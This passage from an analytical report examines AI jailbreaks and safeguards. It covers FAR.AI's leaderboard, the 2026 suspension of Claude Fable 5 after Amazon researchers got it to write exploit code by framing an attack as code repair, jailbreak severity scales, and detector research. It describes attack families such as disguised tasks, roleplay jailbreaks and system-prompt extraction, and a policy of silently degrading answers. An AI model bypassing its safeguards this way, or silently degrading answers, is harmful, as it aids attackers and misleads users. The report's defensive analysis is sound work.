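The lower limit of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend.

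The hundreds of jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini came from combinations the expert chose. On Grok, 77% of these worked for at least one subject, compared with 6% of random combinations. The expert's attacks and the random ones did well on the same subjects, so the expert had mostly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses.

Protection also varied by subject within a single company. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the later Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI had apparently fixed its safeguards only for biology.

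Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. They are probably right, though the test can't distinguish the effect of the layers from the effect of better refusal training. OpenAI had also hired FAR.AI to attack its safeguards before, so it may have had more opportunity than some competitors to prepare for these kinds of techniques.

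### How nobody and somebody can both break a model

In the same summer, and on a subject both tested, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI found them in every round. Timing may partly explain the difference, since FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to block UK AISI's attacks. But UK AISI expected to find more, and the two results would be compatible even without those fixes.

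FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. The researchers left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's responses, because repeating that search across so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Government testers could adjust their attacks after every attempt and see why the monitor had blocked the last one.

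A sample of 1,000 also leaves plenty of room for undiscovered jailbreaks. If a share q of all the combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is

(1 − q)^1000.

This stays above 5% as long as q is below about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. So the random search is consistent with a very large number of working jailbreaks that are rare among the combinations. The expert's 500 failures make this less likely but don't rule it out.

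The automatic graders were also strict. A human check of 600 replies found that they had missed about 24% of the real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would have scored just over 60%, too low to count as universal. Grok and Gemini therefore probably had even more universal jailbreaks than FAR.AI reported, and each count of zero is slightly less impressive.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that a result of zero does not prove that a model is safe. It is good evidence that a person who simply combines well-known techniques will probably fail against Sol or Fable 5, though the same person would probably have succeeded against the chatbots of 2023. The institute's result shows that experts with inside information can succeed against Sol within hours. Neither test measured how long a skilled outsider would take without that information and at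 risk of losing their account.

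## The suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026, a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor led the US government to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic then withdrew the model for everyone. A month later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol even though UK AISI expected to find additional universal jailbreaks of the model's cyber safeguards.

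### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the heavily protected version for the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive computer security.

According to Anthropic, its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak.

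At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive goods and technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

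The government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that the government did not explain the security concern in any detail in its letter, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, called the affair a misunderstanding and complied.

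On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress" in their talks. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, almost three weeks after losing it. The model had been publicly available for three days before the suspension.

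The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. The firm advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to establish their users' nationality.

### What Fable 5 was meant to withhold

Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to offer the public Mythos 5's other abilities without this one. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on this goal by moving staff from other teams.

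Fable 5's classifiers check requests and replies much as the Constitutional Classifiers do. When they block a request, the system notifies the user and sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. If the library's chatbot worked this way, a reader who asked a risky question about a detective novel would get an answer from an older chatbot that had never processed the last chapter.

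In early July, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber request that its classifiers try to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test a company's defences, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now |
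| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

The second category includes the everyday work of many security professionals, and a classifier can't check whether they have permission to do it. Anthropic says it will block requests in this category until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

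Blocked requests in the third category make up most of what Anthropic calls the safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A simple calculation shows why a developer might do this. Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has probability s of being harmful. Let H be the cost of answering a harmful request and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

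s · H > (1 − s) · R, which means s > R / (R + H).

If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. A more capable model can do more damage, so the developer has reason to lower the threshold and refuse more harmless requests, even if its classifier is as accurate as before.

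Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. It expected this to frustrate people, and by 12 June it had acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A prompt that gets slightly past the classifiers may get answers only to the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic thought every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this kind.

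Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The company said this policy hurt its relations with customers.

### The restriction users couldn't see

According to TechDefused, Anthropic's original policy for one of Fable 5's restrictions was "silent degradation", giving users worse results without telling them. After a backlash, Anthropic began telling users when this was happening.

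Secrecy has some value against attackers, because someone who doesn't know why Fable 5 gave a poor answer has less information to work with. But an honest programmer who gets the same answer may blame the model or, worse, trust the answer. If the refusal is visible, she at least knows to look elsewhere and can complain if it was a mistake.

TechDefused also reports restrictions meant to stop other developers from training their own models on Fable 5's output, a practice called distillation. These restrictions had little to do with cyberattacks. Experts told the outlet that Anthropic was aiming them at Chinese laboratories.

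### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's technique belongs to the family of attacks that present a forbidden task as an innocent one. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the researchers rephrased a security attack exercise as a request to repair code. Fable 5 then identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

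Anthropic's two accounts of the finding differ a little. On 12 June, it described a demonstration that had turned up a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for more than two weeks. The omission may have been innocent, since Anthropic published its first statement within hours of receiving the order.

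A well-known hobbyist separately claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic disputed the claim. Anthropic understood that only one potential jailbreak had reached the government, and it traces the order to Amazon's report.

### Anthropic's case that it was minor

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. It reports that many of them found the same vulnerabilities. These models included its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. It names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without a jailbreak.

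If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The results are Anthropic's own, and the company badly wanted its model back on sale. But the weaker models were publicly available, so Amazon or the government could have repeated the tests, and a false claim would have been risky while Anthropic was negotiating with both.

Anthropic also described the behaviour as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", which is harder to accept for the exploit. Anthropic itself lists writing exploits as high-risk and says it blocks their automatic generation. By that standard the safeguards failed, even if the exploit was useless to criminals.

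The tests show that the software flaws described in Amazon's report were easy to find. They leave open whether an attacker could use the same technique to get Fable 5 to find much harder flaws in other software, the kind that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no such ability, but its post describes no experiment on harder targets.

Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, though it admitted knowing little about the specifics. It thought the finding was too trivial to justify such a large response from Washington.

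### The case for acting

The directive cited national security without giving details, so outsiders have to infer much of the officials' reasoning. Officials had some reason for alarm. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards, and Anthropic had judged the unprotected version too dangerous for general release. Three days after the launch, officials knew of a simple rewording that got past those safeguards. They couldn't be sure what another rewording would get the model to do, and Anthropic put the number of people with access in the hundreds of millions.

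Claims officials had heard about Mythos would have added to this. Techzine quotes a claim that the US National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". Someone who believed that might reasonably want the public version switched off before it was examined.

A more general argument for letting someone other than the developer decide is that outside reports have much less influence if the developer can always dismiss a finding by calling it minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that when outsiders report jailbreaks, developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't promise to act. Gleave finds the experience uneven even with good contacts at several of these companies.

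But these arguments support a quick independent check more than they support the government's order. As written, the order would have locked out a Canadian hospital's security team while leaving an American criminal free to use Fable 5. The government had also helped test the safeguards before launch, so it had people who could have tried Amazon's technique on weaker models in a day or two.

Anthropic argued that if regulators applied the same standard to everyone, new releases from all the leading developers would essentially stop. That seems right, because UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Techzine reported that OpenAI was apparently alarmed enough by the affair to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 and release the models in stages.

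Anthropic didn't dispute that governments should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted them to do so under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint suggests a similar approach, since a fixed procedure would also bind developers that prefer to ignore a report.

Judging by what Anthropic has published, the finding was probably minor. The government could still have been right to worry about Fable 5 for reasons it didn't disclose, and the tests on weaker models can't show whether it was.

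### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or how well the classifier blocks variations, which matter more, as the successive versions of DAN showed.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for this increase, so nobody outside the company can weigh it against the classifier's benefit. The fix disrupts debugging, which Anthropic itself classifies as benign, to stop a jailbreak that the company considered harmless.

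The security benefit was probably small too, at least for the flaws Amazon found. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's tests. Rerouting them still serves the classifiers' purpose, which is to withhold what Fable 5 can do and other models can't, even if Opus 4.8 answers. But Opus 4.8's ability to find these flaws suggests that the new classifier mainly served to satisfy the government.

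Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government had found the old safeguards inadequate on 12 June, so CAISI's view of them is the more notable. However, the quotation comes from Anthropic's summary, and CAISI may have put it more cautiously.

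More independent evidence came in July, when FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in the tests behind its *AI Security Leaderboard*. This result supports Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks but provides little evidence about narrow ones like Amazon's.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials expanded early access to models that advance AI capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with help from its technical staff. It promised to notify officials when it finds a significant jailbreak, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that they can test those too. If this arrangement had been in place in June, the two sides might have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before anyone issued an order.

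### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic attributed part of the trouble to the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Developers had no common standard for deciding which to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to intervene. Anthropic began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Mitchell (2026) reported the first draft on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

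The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or "informational" |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as serious as a low one.

To place a jailbreak on the scale, reviewers first score its capability gain from 0 to 4, relative to what the attacker could do with existing tools, including other AI models. For the top score, the jailbroken model must do work at the level of a human expert or save experts a lot of time, and misuse must have severe consequences. A jailbreak scores lower if the model produces a hundred suspected flaws and most aren't real, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the real ones. If the gain is zero, the scoring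 stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Otherwise, the reviewers score three more things. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

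The reviewers add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but never lower. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough, if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using to disrupt power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, including its Fable 5 reporting programme on HackerOne.

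Anthropic doesn't count getting Claude to reveal its standing instructions as a cyber jailbreak, since it publishes those instructions. The trick that embarrassed Microsoft in 2023 would therefore fall outside the scale.

If we accept Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding gave no capability gain and rates CJS-0. Anthropic wrote the draft within weeks of a dispute that it would have won under these rules. The principle is still reasonable, and Amazon itself was one of the partners working on the scale. But the rating depends entirely on the first score, which is what Anthropic and the government had disagreed about. With a common scale, they would have known which experiment to run, but they would still have had to agree on who should run it.

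### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, published Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers only jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards.

In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware called the two proposals strikingly similar and suspected, without confirmation, that Anthropic was involved in both. The Forum also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how severe a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The sum of the scores determines a final rating from low to critical.

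The Forum treats capability gain as the most important score and uses it to set both a minimum and a maximum for the others. It stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero may still be harmful, and that companies should handle it through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

Suppose invited testers find a jailbreak that gets a model to discover one serious, previously unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use. No other tool can find the flaw, and the jailbroken model performs as well as it would without safeguards. The jailbreak can't be adapted to anything else. A novice could use it with a single prompt, and the model would do the remaining work. The testers needed months and special access to find the jailbreak, and they have told only the developer.

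| What reviewers score | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the highest | 3, the highest |
| Breadth or scope | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of use in an attack | Highest score | 3, the highest |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 0 |

These scores total 6 out of 12 under the Forum's framework, three for severity and three for likelihood. The two zeros also lower the provisional level under Anthropic's draft, but its reviewers would probably then raise it. The draft's example of an output that can justify a higher level, even when the technique is narrow, is a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

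If somebody posts the method publicly, the score for ease of discovery rises from zero to the maximum on both scales, and the Forum's total rises from 6 to 9, although neither the model nor the jailbreak has changed. A rating can therefore go out of date as soon as a jailbreak is published, which gives developers another argument for keeping jailbreaks secret.

A different jailbreak could score the same 9 points with no capability gain if it were broad, easy to use and already public, but the Forum's ceiling would keep it from getting a high rating. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it fails. People can already buy that attack on black markets, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it produces a better one.

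### Measuring against a moving baseline

Both proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, examines two decades of these ratings for lessons. A jailbreak's capability gain falls as other tools gain the same abilities, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, whereas a CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall when other programs have similar flaws.

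Comparing a jailbreak with other tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since blocking a capability that criminals already have achieves little. But the comparison includes other companies' models, so a developer with poor safeguards lowers the ratings of jailbreaks of other developers' models. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 cheaply, for example. If Grok 4.5 can do a task, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to do it has little or no capability gain, however badly Fable 5's safeguards failed.

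The rating can also understate future risk. A technique that now unlocks only what weaker models can do might unlock much more on the next model if the developer hasn't fixed the underlying weakness. The Forum advises handling zero-rated jailbreaks through ordinary channels, but this addresses the risk only if those channels work, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that most developers' channels for jailbreaks don't.

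The Forum plans to try Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026. Until then, it advises against relying on the ratings.

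## Comparing the cases: what caused the redesign and what only release revealed

Most of the new safeguards came after the public jailbreaks, but developers also had other reasons to add them. They were already improving their filters, academics were publishing their own attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had written rules about what to do once a model could help someone make a weapon. The order of events therefore doesn't show that the jailbreaks forced developers to act.

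### What the jailbreaks caused

The earliest safeguard layers outside the model predate ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), posted that March, covers almost two years of offering access to GPT-3. By then the company was reviewing what customers planned to build, had its own content classifiers, and had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. Markov and colleagues published a description of OpenAI's moderation classifiers that August, the same month the company began testing GPT-4. DAN didn't exist yet, so it can't have caused any of this.

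The weapons classifiers of 2025 are a harder case. The release of Claude Opus 4 comes close to being an experiment, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 to the same public on the same day but gave the new classifiers only to Opus 4. Anthropic had found Opus 4 substantially better at tasks related to weapons, including tests of how well it could help someone acquire a virus, while Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly. Since the same jailbreakers could attack both models, the difference in protection must have come from the difference in ability.

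The subject matter of the first classifiers also suggests that the ChatGPT jailbreaks of 2023 did not drive the redesign. Those jailbreaks produced advice on fraud and malware and a great deal of offensive text, and classifiers built in response would probably have covered those subjects first. Anthropic's first classifiers in regular service covered only biological weapons, and OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent also screened only for biology.

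A capability threshold determines when a model needs more protection, but not what kind. Public jailbreaks seem to have influenced that choice. Sharma and colleagues say they built the Constitutional Classifiers as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. They name DAN and a later public jailbreak called God-Mode among the attacks that worried them. Users had been sharing universal jailbreaks of this kind for two years.

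The designers also had academic attacks in mind, and expected the output classifier to stop two well-known kinds from research papers, one of which Anthropic had published itself. Academic influence is hard to separate from the public's because researchers also borrowed from the public, as Wei and colleagues did from JailbreakChat.

Public jailbreaks most directly affected how developers find and fix flaws after release. OpenAI's staff were collecting users' jailbreaks for training within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. By 2025, Anthropic was monitoring forums, and its bounty rewarded reports of both new and already public jailbreaks. These practices largely depend on people outside the company looking for jailbreaks.

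| Change | Main cause, on the evidence | Part played by public jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | Customers' misuse of GPT-3 | None at the start |
| Training on known jailbreaks | Attacks by users, testers and researchers | Large |
| Bing's limits on conversation length | Hostile replies in long sessions | Small, since many of these weren't jailbreaks |
| Weapons classifiers and monitors | What the new models could do | Helped to define what they had to withstand |
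| Forum monitoring and fast fixes | Jailbreaks found after release | Large |
| The extra classifier for Fable 5 | The US government's order | None that is clear |

A company's stated reasons for a redesign deserve some suspicion, since it looks better following its own policy than reacting to hobbyists. Comparing Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 is useful because it depends less on what Anthropic says about its motives, although Anthropic itself judged the two models' abilities.

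A bigger difficulty is that the policies weren't independent of the jailbreaks. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, after users had spent most of a year defeating refusals in public. Someone writing rules for dangerous models at that time could hardly have assumed that refusal training would hold. Without public jailbreaks, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably still have put separate monitors on biology by about 2025, because their own testers could also get past refusals. They might have put less work into stopping universal jailbreaks, and they probably wouldn't have built such extensive systems for responding to them.

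### Who found each weakness first

Public jailbreaks can change developers' behaviour without revealing anything new. A company may know about a flaw for months and fix it only once it becomes embarrassing, as OpenAI's staff more or less said had happened with ChatGPT.

| Finding | First known discoverer | Was the type known? | Could invited testers have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay jailbreaks such as DAN | Anthropic's staff, by summer 2022 | Yes | Yes, since internal testers had already done so |
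| Bing's hidden instructions | Users of the limited preview, by 14 February 2023 | Probably | Yes, in a message or two |
| Bing's hostile replies | Users in an Indian trial, November 2022 | Partly | Yes, with enough long sessions |
| A universal jailbreak of Anthropic's demonstration classifiers | A team in the public challenge, February 2025 | Partly | Probably |
| The Fable 5 bypass | Amazon's researchers, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, and they may have been invited |

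It is unclear whether Microsoft's testers had tried to extract Bing's instructions, but the weakness was predictable because the model received those instructions in the same stream of text as the conversation.

Bing's hostile replies are the best candidate for a problem that testers missed and users found. But users in the Indian trial found them first, so even this discovery didn't depend on the launch.

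For its public challenge, Anthropic invited people to attack a demonstration built for the purpose, so it didn't have to rely on an ordinary product release to attract a crowd of attackers. The company already knew some of the tricks attackers might use and had trained the input classifier against them. Government testers with inside information also found universal jailbreaks in later versions.

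The Fable 5 bypass, which thousands of hours of testing had missed, may have come from invited testing rather than from the public. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that it was unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. A source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, the government, rather than the developer, invited the outside testing, which took place after the release.

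We also don't know whether the earlier testers missed it. Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, but one of them could have found a narrow one like Amazon's and considered it unimportant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass, according to IBTimes UK.

None of the five findings required a full public release, and at least two belonged to families of attack that researchers had already described. The closest to a new technique was one that HackAPrompt's organisers believed was original, and it came from a contest. This doesn't show that testers would have found everything, since it is easy to say afterwards that they could have found almost any flaw.

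### What 3,000 hours of testing can miss

Suppose the library's chatbot has a flaw that testers would need 50,000 hours to find on average. If every hour of work has the same small chance of success, the probability of finding the flaw within h hours is

P = 1 − e^(−h/50,000).

A team that works for 3,000 hours has about a 6% chance of finding the flaw (1 − e^(−0.06)). If the library then opens the chatbot to everyone and 50,000 people each spend two hours trying to break it, they work for 100,000 hours in total and have about an 86% chance of finding the flaw (1 − e^(−2)). The public would probably find a flaw that the team missed, even if nobody in the crowd was cleverer than the testers.

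Suppose there are 20 such flaws, all independent. The team has about a 70% chance of finding at least one, but on average it misses about 19. It can truthfully report that its testing worked, even though users can still break the chatbot in its first week.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence a clean result provides. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants in Anthropic's prototype bounty worked for about 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A system that testers could break in 1,600 hours on average would still survive 4,720 hours about 5% of the time. So the bounty is good evidence that the average was more than about 1,600 hours, but it doesn't show whether it was 5,000 or 500,000.

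The assumption of a constant rate fails in several ways, not all of which favour the public. People learn as they work, so a tester's hundredth hour may reveal more than the first. Inside information can raise the rate enormously, and it seems to have done so when UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards within hours. Most users aren't attacking anything, so an hour of ordinary use reveals much less than an hour of testing.

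A small team, however, runs out of ideas. If the library's flaw appeared only in Welsh, which one person in a thousand speaks, a team of 30 people picked at random would have about a 3% chance of including a Welsh speaker. Without one, more hours of testing wouldn't help much. Among 3,000 users, the chance of having at least one Welsh speaker is about 95%. This is probably the best reason to think that testing by a crowd differs from longer testing by a small team, and a developer can act on it without a release by choosing more varied testers. Users also copy one another. Once someone posts a jailbreak, everyone else's success rate jumps, whereas testers who work separately may never hear of each other's progress.

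### What users actually try

Release is probably more necessary for learning about use than for discovering attacks, which testers can invent themselves. Testers can't easily reproduce how millions of people combine techniques, how fast those techniques change, or how often a safeguard blocks someone harmless.

For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and two other universities searched two collections of real chatbot conversations with users who had not been asked to bypass safeguards. They started with conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged, then kept only the 16,854 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model.

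The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics, meaning single elements of a jailbreak, such as a change of tone, format or setting. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, looking for these tactics and any new ones. It recorded 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped by the similarity of their definitions into 5,688 clusters. They did the same for other collections of prompts:

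| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Clusters of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 16,854 | 6.3 | 5,688 |
| Jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection | 666 | 6.6 | 510 |
| An automated attack method from research | 400 | 4.6 | 162 |
| Anthropic's public data for training harmless models | 500 | 1.8 | 66 |

The 5,688 clusters come from a sample 25 to 40 times as large as the others, so the second and fourth rows make a fairer comparison. From roughly similar numbers of prompts, the forum jailbreaks yielded nearly eight times as many kinds of tactic as Anthropic's data, which paid workers produced in the early days of this research, perhaps partly because simpler tactics worked on the models of that time.

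The researchers call some of the tactics novel because nobody had documented them systematically, but many seem to be variations on families that Wei and colleagues had already explained. The filtering shows only that the prompts worked on one weakly protected model, so some may have failed on the chatbots people were using.

Combining users' tactics produced more varied attacks, but they were barely more successful. Against GPT-4, the researchers' method eventually succeeded on 80% of 159 harmful requests, and a leading automated method succeeded on 79%. When the researchers scored both methods on finding up to five different attacks for each request, the rates were 60% and 45%. A developer that trains against one successful attack at a time would benefit from having more varied attacks.

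The researchers then used the tactics to train a small open model, adding 200,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. Some of the harmless ones were written to look like jailbreaks. Attacks made by the same method succeeded 1.7% of the time against this model, compared with 60.4% against a model trained on an existing general dataset. The new model refused only 1.6% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. When the researchers left out the harmless examples, attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but the model refused 54.4% of the harmless lookalikes. Developers who train on users' jailbreaks therefore also need examples of harmless requests written in a similar style.

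### How fast a detector goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how an unchanged safeguard performs as jailbreaks change. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dating from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat. For each day, the researchers drew ten of that day's prompts at random. Half the time they favoured prompts with the most votes, to imitate newcomers who use whatever is popular. The rest of the time they favoured prompts whose votes were rising fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest trends. Most of the other jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which the researchers had to relabel by hand. Only about a third of the 2,674 prompts they examined from it were universal jailbreaks, and many of the rest were roleplay scenarios written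 for a single purpose.

A detector, a kind of input classifier, trained on data from the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first. Nine months later it missed 5.5%, still a small share but about 27 times the initial rate.

Retraining the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts solved most of the problem. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the version that was never retrained missed about 4%. Having people label every prompt was no better. Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could still recognise most of the next week's jailbreaks.

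The retrained detector failed on two new kinds of attack, in which a computer searches for effective text. Neither method appeared in the data, and the detector caught 9% of one and 12% of the other. Another approach replaced the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with ten other harmful requests and checked how many kinds of harmful answer came back. It caught 40% and 59% of the same attacks because it tested the prompt's effect instead of its appearance, but it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

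The drift may look slow partly because of how Piet and colleagues built the data. The 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat contain only 76 distinct jailbreaks, and votes on a website are a rough substitute for what people typed into ChatGPT. The researchers also left out narrow jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages, and they assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade this particular detector. Real attackers would try to evade it, so a detector in real use would probably become outdated faster.

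While checking supposedly harmless conversations, the researchers found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts, or roughly one in 365. They looked only at prompts that had produced a flagged reply, so they may have missed some. At that rate, a million prompts would contain about 2,700 jailbreaks. A detector that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts would stop about 10,000 innocent requests, far more than the number of jailbreaks. At 0.1% it would stop about 1,000. Nearly every prompt in a red-teaming exercise is an attack, so the exercise wouldn't show how many innocent requests a detector would block in ordinary use.

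### Learning from a single attack

If some jailbreaks will always get through, a developer might do better to concentrate on stopping the second attempt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much one example of an attack could improve a safeguard.

The researchers chose six published strategies for jailbreaking and three language models, each protected by a separate input classifier. For each strategy, they gave the defence one successful attack. Another language model summarised how the attack worked, then made 1,000 attempts to imitate it for other harmful requests. The researchers trained the classifier on these imitations and ordinary harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as many harmless requests as before.

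Further attacks using the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often. To represent attackers who adapt, the researchers had also prepared a variant of each strategy that the defence had never seen, and these variants succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set.

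Peng and colleagues also tried a defence that matched patterns in the text and needed less computing power. Much like OpenAI's fix of November 2023, it worked well against repeats of the same attack but noticeably less well against variants.

The attackers in this experiment were programs that followed fixed strategies and did not adapt to the new classifier. The researchers also assumed that the developer would notice the first successful jailbreak after it happened. In Anthropic's later and more realistic test, which used prompts from its own red-teaming, training on variations of older attacks cut the success of newer ones about twentyfold. That is closer to the reduction Peng and colleagues found for variants of an attack than to the one they found for repeats. Anthropic calls their research an important part of why it believes it can repair its safeguards quickly.

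The method needs at least one example of each attack, but the example can come from any source, such as a forum post, a bounty report or a tester's notes. If one example is enough to block most similar attacks, a developer gains less from having thousands of people repeat the attack.

### Release as a test

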